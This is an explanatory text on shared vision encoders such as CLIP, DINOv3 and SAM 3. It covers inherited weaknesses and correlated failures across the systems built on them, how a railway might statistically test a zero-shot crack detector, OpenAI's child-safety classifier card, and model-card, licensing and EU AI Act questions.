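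The test had 300 questions about 150 pairs of pictures. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Chat models earned a point only if they answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would score 25%. All except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model that can't tell the pictures apart can easily score below chance, because it may give the same answer for both and earn nothing when the correct answers differ.

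The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and made a simpler version of the test for CLIP and similar models. These models had to match two pictures with two descriptions.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Orientation | Counting | Colour and appearance | Average of all nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large | 428 million | 75.5% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
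| DFN, huge | 986 million | 83.4% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| EVA02, largest | 5 billion | 82.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object. Each kind had just 15 pairs, so a single pair is worth 6.7 points. Two chat models that use CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This fits the idea that they inherited its faults, but a correlation over nine kinds can't prove it. The researchers chose pairs that confused CLIP, so the scores don't show how often such confusion occurs in ordinary pictures.

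*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, a later study by Li, Koh and Du (2024), questions whether the encoder loses the missing details. The study used pairs of pictures that differed in whether an object was on the left or the right. The CLIP embeddings of each pair were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, and CLIP matched the pictures with descriptions no better than chance. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder, was right almost every time.

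A very small difference between embeddings can still carry the answer, provided the head can use it. If the encoder has discarded a detail, every system built on it needs a new encoder, but if the detail is still there, a better head may be enough. An engineer can test this by training a simple head to distinguish pictures that differ in that detail, then trying it on new examples. Success would show that the information is available, but failure might only mean that the head was too simple.

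### Whether fine-tuning removes bias

*When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that bias in the original model can persist after fine-tuning, even when the new data does not contain it. However, Wang and Russakovsky found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could often correct inherited bias with little loss of accuracy.

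These results are compatible, because fine-tuning mainly corrects mistakes that show up in the new examples. Suppose an encoder links helmets with men, and a site manager fine-tunes it on 1,000 photographs that include only ten women. The model could miss most of the women's helmets and still classify about 99% of the photographs correctly. If the manager added 200 photographs of women, with and without helmets, the same mistake would add much more to the training error. The model might still make it in situations the new photographs don't cover, such as women photographed from behind.

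The manager also can't choose those photographs without knowing about the bias. Training only a head leaves the encoder's associations in place, although the head can learn to give them less weight.

### When several systems fail the same person

Shared faults can also cause several systems to fail the same person. Suppose three companies use software to check selfies when people open an account, and each system wrongly rejects 5% of applicants. If the errors are independent, all three systems wrongly reject 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of applicants, or one in 8,000. If the systems make exactly the same errors, it is one in 20. Each company would measure a 5% error rate in both cases, but in the second, the other two companies would also reject everyone it wrongly rejected.

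Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 in *Picking on the Same Person*. They call it outcome homogenisation, and one way to measure it is to divide the observed rate of failure by all systems by the rate expected from independent errors:

H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails)]

H would be 1 if the systems failed independently. In the example with identical errors, H is 0.05 divided by 0.000125, or 400. The researchers found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The results for sharing a general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how people had adapted it, so a shared encoder is not enough to conclude that systems will fail the same people.

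In a later study of commercial systems, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues reported that every available system misclassified some of the same people. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. A company could therefore report steady progress that did little for the people every system misclassified.

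Correlated errors also weaken backups. A railway might install two crack detectors that each miss 2% of cracks and expect only 0.04% of cracks to get past both. If the detectors share an encoder that doesn't detect cracks filled with snow, the figure could be close to 2%. The railway can measure it by testing both detectors on the same photographs and counting the cracks that both miss.

### What it costs to strengthen an encoder

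One defence is to train the encoder to give similar embeddings for an image before and after an attack. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested a leading method, DeACL, on an encoder from the DINO family. They used attacks on the embedding and attacks designed for a particular task and head. The table gives accuracy for classification, overlap for segmentation and error for depth (lower is better).

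| Task | Encoder | Ordinary images | Attack on the embedding | Attack designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-10) | Original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| | Strengthened | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Segmenting street scenes (Cityscapes) | Original | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| | Strengthened | 36% | 31% | 3% |
| Estimating depth indoors (NYU Depth v2) | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
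| | Strengthened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

The method worked well against attackers who knew only the encoder but hardly helped against those who also knew the task and head. It also reduced performance on ordinary images, especially street scenes, where the encoder lost a fifth of its score. This loss might be worthwhile for a website that strangers try to fool, but a biologist with cameras in a forest would lose accuracy to defend against attacks that will probably never happen.

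Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of attack, possibly including attacks on each intended task, but a developer can't do that for a use it has not foreseen.

### Combining different encoders

Another approach is to use two encoders with different weaknesses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested chat models that blended CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings in different proportions. Adding more DINOv2 improved the answers about visual details until it made up about three-quarters of the mixture. But the models became worse at following instructions, with a sharp drop when DINOv2 reached 87.5%. Giving the language model alternating embeddings from the two encoders, instead of a blend, improved the visual answers without this loss, but the system then has to run both encoders for every picture.

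Using different encoders could also help against altered images. In Pulfer and colleagues' experiments, images altered to fool one encoder often failed to fool another that was trained differently. A deployer could run two systems with different encoders and send the image to a person when the two disagree. But the encoders have to differ substantially, since Hu and colleagues' attacks worked across several versions of CLIP. An attacker who knows about both encoders could also try to fool them at the same time.

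A deployer may not know which encoder a product contains. Two security companies could sell tools for searching camera footage under different names and use the same open-source CLIP model. A customer who buys both as a precaution would get much the same errors from each, so buyers have good reason to ask each seller which encoder it uses.

### One test and one repair for many users

Organisations that use the same encoder can also share the cost of testing it. Suppose a thorough search for triggers, pictures the encoder confuses, and weaknesses under attack costs $200,000. Few museums could pay for that, but if 1,000 organisations split the cost, each would pay $200. Each would then need to check that its downloaded file is identical to the one the testers examined, because a tampered copy could have the same name.

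A test of the encoder should cover several kinds of task. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that earlier work on securing encoders mostly tested classification, and a good result on classification can give users of segmentation or depth estimation false confidence. Testing the encoder also can't find faults that come from a deployer's label set, threshold or head.

The strongest argument for sharing a model is that one repair can help every system built on it. If every museum trained its own model, their errors might be less alike, but each museum would have to find and correct its own. With a shared encoder, when a hospital discovers a fault, the developer can release a new version that also protects museums and railways. A large developer can also afford specialists whom none of these organisations could hire.

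The repair helps only deployers who install it, however, and a new encoder usually produces different embeddings. Deployers may have to retrain their heads, choose new thresholds and repeat their tests. A company such as Verkada, which stores embeddings for later searches, might also have to reprocess its saved pictures, because embeddings from the old and new encoders may not be comparable. DeACL reduces this difficulty by training the strengthened encoder to keep its embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones. A deployer would still need to check that the old head works, since a small shift could push a borderline crack's score below the threshold.

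## Testing a model for one particular use

To find out how many cracks its own system will miss, a railway needs an in-domain test, which uses pictures of its own track and the prompt and label set that its staff will use. A test of a shared encoder cannot measure this, because the number missed also depends on the camera, wording and threshold the railway chose. In an invented example, a railway's inspection train photographs 60,000 metres of rail a night, one metre per picture, and the railway wants a general-purpose vision model to search the pictures for cracks. One picture in 2,000 shows a crack.

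### The hazards and the setup

The railway's engineers start by listing what could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | How it could do harm | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a crack | The rail breaks under a train | The next inspection on foot |
| The model flags sound rail | Inspectors walk a live line for nothing, and may begin to ignore alerts | Someone who looks at the photograph first |
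| Mud covers the lens | The software counts the rail as intact | A check on picture quality |
| The photograph carries the wrong location | Inspectors search the wrong stretch of track | Markers visible beside the rail |
| Managers cut inspections because they trust the tool | Missed cracks stay in the track for longer | A rule about when inspections may change |

An accuracy test measures only the first two. The last depends on managers, and could make a tolerable miss rate dangerous even if the software doesn't change.

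The engineers then keep constant everything that affects the answer: the model version, the prompt, the label set, the threshold, and the way the software shrinks or crops each picture. If a company hosts the model, the railway needs a dated version that the company won't replace without notice. The engineers also write down what counts as a crack, for instance any break in the surface at least 10 millimetres long, including one partly filled with snow, so that two people can label the same photograph and compare answers.

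### How many cracks the test needs

The railway decides that the model may miss at most 1% of cracks. The formula for a perfect record on a benchmark suite also works for cracks. If the model finds all 299 cracks in a test, the railway can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A test that allows some misses needs more cracks.

| Misses allowed | Cracks needed | Photographs to sample at random |
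|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 598,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 946,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,256,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,546,000 |

At 20 cents a photograph, labelling the 598,000 pictures in the first row would cost about $120,000. The pictures would also have to show about 600 kilometres of different track, because ten nights on the same 60 kilometres would mostly produce ten pictures of each crack. A model that finds a crack in one of those pictures will probably find it in the others.

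The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with 299 cracks, see one miss and continue to 473, they give a bad model a second chance to pass. But the test in the first row often fails good models. A model that misses only 0.5% of cracks, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of finding all 299. With 773 cracks and three misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 46%.

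Rejecting a bad model takes far fewer pictures than approving a good one. A model that misses 10% of cracks has a 99.5% chance of missing at least one of the first 50. General models did poorly on industrial pictures when given only a typed name, so the railway should probably test 50 pictures of cracks before it pays for more.

False alarms are easier to measure because undamaged rail is plentiful. If the model flags none of 3,000 photographs of undamaged rail, the railway can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 60 false alerts a night.

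### Cheaper ways to collect cracks

Instead of sampling at random, the railway could take 299 cracks from its repair records, which would save nearly all of the $120,000, but the records contain only cracks that somebody noticed. For example, hairline cracks might make up 20% of all cracks but only 5% of those in the records. If the model misses 10% of hairline cracks and 0.5% of the others, it misses 2.4% of all cracks but only 0.98% of cracks like those in the records, which is just inside the limit.

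The railway can correct for this if it knows the true proportions. It can test the model on hairline and wider cracks separately, then weight each miss rate by that type's share of real cracks. To learn those shares, it needs some cracks that nobody found by eye, such as surface cracks that ultrasonic probes detected.

Another shortcut is to label every picture the model flags and only a sample of the rest, but this can leave many missed cracks undetected. If the model flags 6,000 of the 598,000 pictures, and labellers check 3,000 of the remaining 592,000 and find no cracks, the share of the remainder with cracks could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be 592 pictures, about twice as many as the railway expects in the whole collection. Sampling mostly pictures that scored just below the threshold will usually find misses faster, but it provides little information about cracks the model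 scored near zero.

Synthetic pictures can supply conditions that rarely occur. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose using an image generator to produce varied test scenes from a written requirement. The railway could have hundreds of pictures of snow-filled cracks by the afternoon instead of waiting for snow. But a generator tends to draw what people photograph and describe, so its cracks may be wide, dark and centred. To check for this, the engineers can test the model on 50 real cracks in snow and 50 synthetic ones. If it misses five real cracks and no synthetic ones, the synthetic ones are probably too easy.

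Either way, a synthetic crack that the model misses is worth investigating, while one that it finds should not count towards the 299.

### Rare conditions and groups of failures

If only ten of the 299 cracks were photographed in snow, the model could find all ten and still have a miss rate as high as 26% in snow. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of five conditions, the railway would need 1,495 cracks. It could use fewer for a condition where it has another safeguard. For example, it could test the model on 59 cracks in snow, which would put the miss rate there below 5% if the model found them all, and add inspections on foot whenever there is snow on the line.

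The engineers choose these conditions from experience, so they may overlook one. Software can search for groups of similar pictures on which a model often fails. Domino, a method Stanford researchers published in 2022, uses embeddings from a model like CLIP to group pictures that look alike and produce the same kind of error. It then describes each group with the phrase whose embedding lies closest to it. In 1,235 trials where the researchers already knew the problem group, Domino found it in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

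If the software finds no group of similar errors, that means little, but a group it does find could save a lot of work. The railway will have perhaps three or four missed cracks for the software to sort, and hundreds of false alarms. The railway might learn that welds and the shadows of signal posts cause most of the false alarms. The engineers should confirm any such group on new pictures, because software that tries enough groupings will find some on which the model appears to do badly just by chance.

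### Unfamiliar pictures and abstention

CLIP can confidently label a photograph of a dog "cracked rail", so some methods try to detect unfamiliar pictures before the system answers. Maximum Concept Matching, a method from 2022, does this using the highest label probability, calculated after scaling down the similarity scores so that small differences count for less. Researchers tested it with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the familiar ones. When they set it to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it also accepted about 43% of pictures from four unrelated collections.

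The method would do worse with the railway's three labels, because it still depends only on the differences between the cosines, which were identical for the dog and the rail. The highest cosine would be more useful here, since it was 0.27 for the rail and 0.15 for the dog. A minimum of 0.20 would reject the dog but not the picture of a crack full of snow, which still looks very much like a rail.

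The system can abstain on doubtful pictures of rails and pass them to a human reviewer. Suppose the model alone misses 2% of cracks, three-quarters of those misses are in the pictures it passes on, and the reviewer spots 90% of them. The system then misses 0.65% of cracks in all, 0.5% because the model was wrongly confident and 0.15% because the reviewer overlooked them. If the system passes on 2% of the night's pictures, the reviewer has to look at 1,200, which takes nearly seven hours at 20 seconds each.

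The three-quarters and 90% figures are guesses until the railway tests the model and the reviewer together, with pictures of real cracks mixed into the reviewer's ordinary work. A person may not stay alert through hundreds of pictures of undamaged rail.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of deciding when to abstain that comes with a guarantee. Instead of one label, the system returns a set of labels, which contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. The engineers first take n labelled pictures, called the calibration set, and score how badly the model did on each:

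a_i = 1 − p(true label of picture i)

They choose an error rate ε, put the scores in order from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is q. For a new picture x, the system returns every label that satisfies:

1 − p(k|x) ≤ q

With 999 pictures and ε = 1%, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.93, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 7%. The rail photograph has probabilities of 70.5% for "cracked rail", 25.9% for "intact rail" and 3.5% for leaves, so the system returns the first two labels and a person decides between them. No person checks a photograph if the system returns only "intact rail".

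The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, but a poor model returns larger sets, which creates more work for people. Conf-OT, a 2025 method for models like CLIP, adjusts the model's output to the calibration pictures and the new, unlabelled ones together. In tests on 15 datasets, it reduced the size of the sets by up to 20% and kept the guarantee.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. A system that always answered "intact rail" would be right about 99.95% of this railway's photographs and would miss every crack. The engineers should therefore calibrate on cracks alone. If they use 299 cracks and set q at the highest score, so that the system would have missed none of them, they can be 95% confident that it will miss fewer than 1% of new cracks.

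That is the same conclusion as in the flawless test, and any model can reach it, because q is adjusted until every crack is caught. But catching every crack can cause many false alarms. If the lowest probability the model gave any crack was 7%, and 9% of intact pictures score at least that high, the system will flag about 5,400 sound rails a night. A person would need 15 hours to check them at ten seconds each. Even a bad crack detector can meet a limit on misses by sending nearly everything to a person, so the railway has to limit false alarms as well.

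All this assumes that the calibration pictures and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Winter breaks that assumption. Suppose the system misses 1% of cracks in the conditions the engineers calibrated for but 15% in snow. If a fifth of the winter's cracks are in snow, the miss rate is 3.8%, nearly four times the promised maximum. The system's output doesn't reveal the increase, because it is "intact rail" for both a missed snow-filled crack and a sound rail.

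In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy for machines that steer by camera. They record how often the vision system is wrong and express each error rate as a range. Software uses these ranges to calculate the worst-case chance of an unsafe run. When the machine moves to a new place, they collect data there and estimate the probability that the error rates still lie within the ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 98% of runs will be safe.

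If conditions change a lot, the first figure falls, and the operator can see that the second may no longer hold. Peper and colleagues tested this method on an artificial route-following task and a simulated car that had to climb a hill, and it reliably distinguished changed conditions from unchanged ones. Both tasks are much simpler than inspecting a railway in winter. The method also needs data from the new conditions, so someone still has to photograph the rails in snow.

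### Testing one vision model with another

Labelled pictures are expensive, so an engineer might use a second model for some of the testing. Mavridou and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center, propose several ways to use a vision-language model such as CLIP for this.

CLIP can help measure what a test set covers. It compares each unlabelled picture with a phrase such as "rail in snow" and counts the picture as a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A railway could learn in minutes that only a dozen of its pictures seem to show snow. CLIP can also help monitor a system while it runs. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of an experimental rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. For each frame, CLIP judges whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone, and other software checks that these events happen in the required order.

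A third use is to find out why a model was wrong. Engineers build a map from the tested model's embeddings to CLIP's, then check whether its embedding of a truck, once mapped, is close to CLIP's embeddings of "metallic" and "rectangular". If those concepts are missing, the fault is probably in the encoder; if they are present, it is probably in the head.

These are ideas for research, and the proposal includes no measurements of how well they work. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that such models still handle complicated spatial relationships poorly. The model that labels the test pictures may also make the same mistakes as the model being tested. If CLIP labels the railway's test pictures, and both CLIP and the crack detector mistake snow-filled cracks for sound rail, the measured miss rate in snow will be zero.

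A tester with a different encoder would help, and so would checking a few hundred of its labels by hand. The risk also depends on how the tester is used. If it only suggests photographs for people to examine, its mistakes waste time or leave some cracks unexamined. But they can hide errors that the test should find if its labels are treated as the correct answers.

### Running beside the inspectors

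A model that passes on stored photographs should next run alongside the existing inspection, without affecting any decision. The inspectors must not see its results before they finish, or the comparison is worthless. After three months, the railway checks every reported crack on the track and counts what the model and the inspectors each found.

| Who found the crack | Number of cracks |
|---|---|
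| Both | 150 |
| Inspectors only | 6 |
| Model only | 20 |

The model missed 6 of the 156 cracks the inspectors found, or 3.8%, which is well above the engineers' limit of 1%. But the inspectors missed 20 of the 170 cracks the model found, or 11.8%. Someone comparing the model with the inspectors it would replace might therefore approve it, although the engineers would not.

On these figures, the railway should use both the model and the inspectors. Together they found 176 cracks, 20 more than the inspectors alone. If the railway dropped the inspections, it would miss cracks like the six that only the inspectors found, and it would no longer have an independent way to notice when the model got worse. Neither percentage includes cracks that both missed, perhaps because grease covered them.

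### Monitoring and retesting

When targets are rare, checking a random sample of unflagged pictures is a poor way to monitor a system in use. If the model misses 1% of cracks and one picture in 2,000 shows a crack, a missed crack appears about once in 200,000 pictures. A person checking 200 pictures a night would find one about every 1,000 nights. Even if the miss rate rose to 20%, they would find one only about every 50 nights.

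The railway can get a faster warning by running 50 photographs of known cracks through the system each night. If an update has changed the software, some scores will change by the next morning. This would not reveal a dirty lens, since the stored photographs are clean. To detect one, the engineers can monitor the brightness and sharpness of new pictures, the share the system flags and the share it passes to people. They can also photograph a few damaged rails placed beside the track at a depot, which tests the camera and the model together.

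The engineers should write down in advance what will require a new test, because people will already depend on the system by the time one is needed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt, label set or image processing | The full test |
| New threshold | The count of misses and false alarms, from stored scores |
| New camera, lens or mounting height | The full test, with new photographs |
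| New region, type of rail or season | A test on cracks from those conditions |
| Someone finds a crack that the model missed | A search for similar cracks, then a test on them |
| Managers plan fewer inspections | The calculation of expected harm, and the limit on misses |

The railway has to repeat the test for each new version, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement, because a model that is better at most tasks can be worse at finding hairline cracks in wet steel.

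### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card is a rare public example of assessing a model for one particular use. It covers tests on stored images, tests on live uploads, results by demographic group, trials by partners, and the choice of which version to release. Companies already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but new images have no fingerprint on file, so companies also need a model that can classify them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* had criticized the wide use of such models with little standard documentation of where they fail.

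The stored images came from past cases, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of abuse. Few other sources could lawfully supply them, but past cases, like the railway's repair records, include only what somebody found.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also says that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This restates the same result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. Reviewers would have about half as many harmless pictures to look through. The estimate does not measure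 how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three partners tried the classifier on their own material. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures can't be ranked or averaged, because the first describes false alarms at a strict threshold, the second describes what a company did after cases were flagged, and the third describes how many cases of one kind the classifier caught.

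The demographic results are the most troubling. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others. If real uploads resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is 2.5 to 4 times as likely to escape detection as abuse of children in the other groups.

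Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, because no other developer of such a classifier has released comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether rival products are better. The praise is fair, but OpenAI released the classifier without closing the gap. A company that uses it could look for a lower threshold that catches more of these images, but reviewers would then have to check more harmless pictures. The company would have to apply the threshold to every picture, since it does not know in advance who is in each one.

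The card lists other weaknesses. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, whose free review software included the classifier at launch, mentions that the classifier performs worse on the youngest children and has not been tested on video. It also repeats a warning that the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a stored test set and live traffic, usually because abuse images are far rarer among ordinary uploads.

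OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them. This resembles the conditions in a chip's safety manual, except that OpenAI checks one of its conditions before it provides the product.

Testing several versions of a model and releasing whichever passes raises the chance that the released version passed by luck, and this applies to the railway too. A model that misses exactly 1% of cracks has about a 5% chance of passing the test on 299 cracks. If engineers test ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming independent results. They should choose among versions using one set of cracks and test the chosen version on another.

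### Whether testing cancels the savings

People choose zero-shot models to avoid labelling pictures, so a test that needs hundreds of labelled cracks seems to remove the reason for using one. With 299 labelled cracks, the railway could have trained a specialised detector, which would probably work better.

This objection is largely right for the railway. Labelling a training set might cost $1,000, as in the museum's case, while the random sample for the test costs about $120,000. A zero-shot model saves only the $1,000. But a specialised detector needs the same test, so the choice between them should depend on which works better, not on the price of labels.

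The zero-shot model still lets the railway start earlier. The railway can try five models on 50 cracks in a week, and drop the idea if all of them fail. It can also use the general model's results to find cracks for training a specialist model, as long as it keeps the final test set separate. It can reuse that test set on next year's version of the model, provided nobody has used those pictures to tune the new version.

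The museum that wants pictures of locomotives with snowploughs, by contrast, might accept missing up to 20% of them. If the model found all of 14 known examples, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than this. A volunteer who remembers a few such photographs and finds the rest by leafing through one old album could do the whole test in a morning.

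## Who is responsible for the assessment

In CLIP's model card, the document that describes the model and its limits, OpenAI leaves the assessment to whoever wants to use the model. It rules out every deployed use, and it advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, without thorough testing in the intended domain with a fixed set of labels. Yet one version of CLIP had 6,420,782 downloads in a month, according to a 23 August 2026 copy of its page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts downloadable models.

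That is roughly 200,000 downloads a day, but the count measures requests for files. One product can make thousands of requests if it fetches the model each time a new server starts, while another company might download the model once and run it on millions of pictures a day. Some of the downloads are presumably for research, which the card allows. The figure shows that demand for a model from 2021 is still high, but not how many people have deployed CLIP against OpenAI's advice or how many of them tested it first. Verkada's description of its own camera search is better evidence that companies build products on models of this kind.

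### What the developer and the deployer each know

| Question | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model train on? | Knows, at least in outline | Usually doesn't know |
| Which prompt, labels and threshold are in use? | May see the prompts if it hosts the model | Knows, or can find out |
| How many targets does the system miss in this setting? | Can't measure it without the deployer's pictures | Can measure it with labelled pictures |
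| What happens after an error? | Rarely finds out | Can find out, if staff report errors |
| Do other organisations' systems make the same error? | Finds out only if they report it | Usually doesn't know |

Often another company builds the model into a product and sells it. It may know its typical customer and have engineers who can run a test, but it doesn't know the training data or each customer's camera.

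A developer that hosts its model can in principle look at the pictures and prompts that customers send. But it can't tell from a request to find cracks in a photograph of a rail whether an inspector will check the answer before trains use the track. Customers may also have good reasons to object to the developer looking at their pictures.

A developer that offers its model for download doesn't even see the prompts. Meta's *SAM License* (2025), which covers SAM 3, states that Meta processes no information about how people use the model. People do have to apply for access, but according to Meta's *sam3 / README.md*, Meta asks applicants for their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, not their intended use. Two applicants volunteered that information after Meta refused them. *Request for reconsideration of SAM3 access* came from a student interested in medical images, and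 *Request to Reconsider My Rejected SAM3 Repository Access Application* came from someone who wanted to study remote sensing images.

The form doesn't control who gets the model either, because Hugging Face's *SAM3* page offers a copy of the weights without one. People also adapt models and pass them on. Kornia, for example, distributes a converted version of Meta's DINOv3 encoder that can help small devices recognise places. Someone who downloads this version may never visit a page that Meta controls.

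### What model cards and licences ask of users

Model cards differ greatly in what they rule out. The model card in *Segment Anything*, Meta's 2023 paper on the first SAM, was much more permissive than CLIP's. It gave the intended use as "any prompt-based segmentation task". The table compares four newer or better-known cases. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models, which includes Qwen3-VL.

| Model | What the developer rules out | What it asks of users |
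|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All deployed uses, and surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs | Test in-domain with a fixed label set, in English only |
| SAM 3 | Complex descriptions, subjective judgements about people or objects, and uses that trade controls prohibit | Evaluate safety for their own use |
| DINOv3 | Uses that trade controls prohibit | Decide whether the use is appropriate, and name the model when distributing it |
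| Qwen chat models | Some high-risk uses, among others, in a policy that the model cards don't mention | Find and follow the policy |

In SAM 3's card, Carion and colleagues "implore users to use their best judgment". Its warning against subjective judgements is useful because it covers searches for a "suspicious person". But the card doesn't specify how many pictures a railway should test or what result would be good enough. The licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate. It requires them to obey privacy law and rules out uses that trade controls prohibit, including some military and nuclear ones. It has no specific ban on surveillance or medical use. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, but only if it learns of the breach.

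Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) has nearly the same terms and also requires anyone who distributes the model or something derived from it to display "Built with DINOv3". This label could help a customer avoid buying two products with the same encoder. But a company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the results may not have to display it, because the rule applies to distribution.

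*Model Card for DINOv3*, read here in a copy that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, gives some information that a deployer could not easily discover alone. It reports a notable drop in performance on images from the lowest-income group compared with the highest, and a gap between Europe and Africa. It recommends fine-tuning only as a last resort and says that fine-tuning is expected to increase bias. That advice may not suit a railway, which could improve both accuracy and security by fine-tuning on its own photographs.

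More popular models do not have better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All but two had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. The best predictor of how often a card used safety-related words was which company had written it, while the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

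Word counts probably overstate the share of cards with useful safety information, because the researchers' list for information security, the most common topic, includes "capabilities" and "availability", words that could appear in any description of a model. Chae and colleagues also found that many warnings were too general to act on, such as a statement that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested this.

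Usage policies are hard to enforce too. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without restricting what people do with the model. Alibaba has a separate usage policy, but it conflicts with that licence, and many users will never see it. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of downloadable models often have no practical way to detect misuse.

One proposal is a standard safety card, with a licence that includes the use policy. The card would list the model's origins, its known failures and what nobody has tested. The card would help, but its template suits chat models better than SAM 3. It has fields for role-play tricks and requests for malicious code, but none for how the label set affects results or for the share of targets the model misses with a given type of camera.

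Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform people, and reply that the readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That may be true of engineers who download weights, but it is much less true of a receptionist who types a description into a camera search and will probably never see the card for the model it uses.

### Whether EU law treats vision models as general-purpose

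The European Union's AI Act could require some developers to share information about their models. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose AI models must give companies that build on those models information about the intended tasks, the inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

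Whether the EU's obligations for general-purpose AI cover a vision model depends partly on what the model produces. The European Commission explains how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and summarises the test in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

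SAM 3 probably meets the first condition. The number of operations in training is roughly:

C = 3,600 × u × (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hours of work on each type of chip, r₁ and r₂ are the chips' maximum speeds in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the training achieved. Carion and colleagues report 172,000 hours on A100 chips and 86,000 on H200 chips. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, r₁ is about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ and r₂ about 9.89 × 10¹⁴. That gives C ≈ u × 5 × 10²³, so SAM 3 passes the threshold if its training ran at more than a fifth of maximum speed, which is likely.

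SAM 3 returns outlines, CLIP returns similarity scores and DINOv3 returns embeddings. None of them meets the second condition, because none generates language, images or video. Qwen3-VL meets it because it answers in text. An image generator such as Vision Banana can also meet it, even when a user asks for the same outlines that SAM 3 would produce. The test therefore classifies models by the form of their output, although a missed crack is equally dangerous whatever form the output takes.

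A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality". According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines don't define that phrase, but they give weather modelling as an example of a task likely to be too narrow. A lawyer could argue that SAM 3 does only one task, segmentation, or that it does thousands, because it can outline anything a user can name. The argument for including DINOv3 seems stronger, because its embeddings support classification, depth estimation and tracking. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

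A developer may be exempt from sharing this documentation for a general-purpose model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models. Meta's restrictions on use make it doubtful that the SAM and DINOv3 licences qualify.

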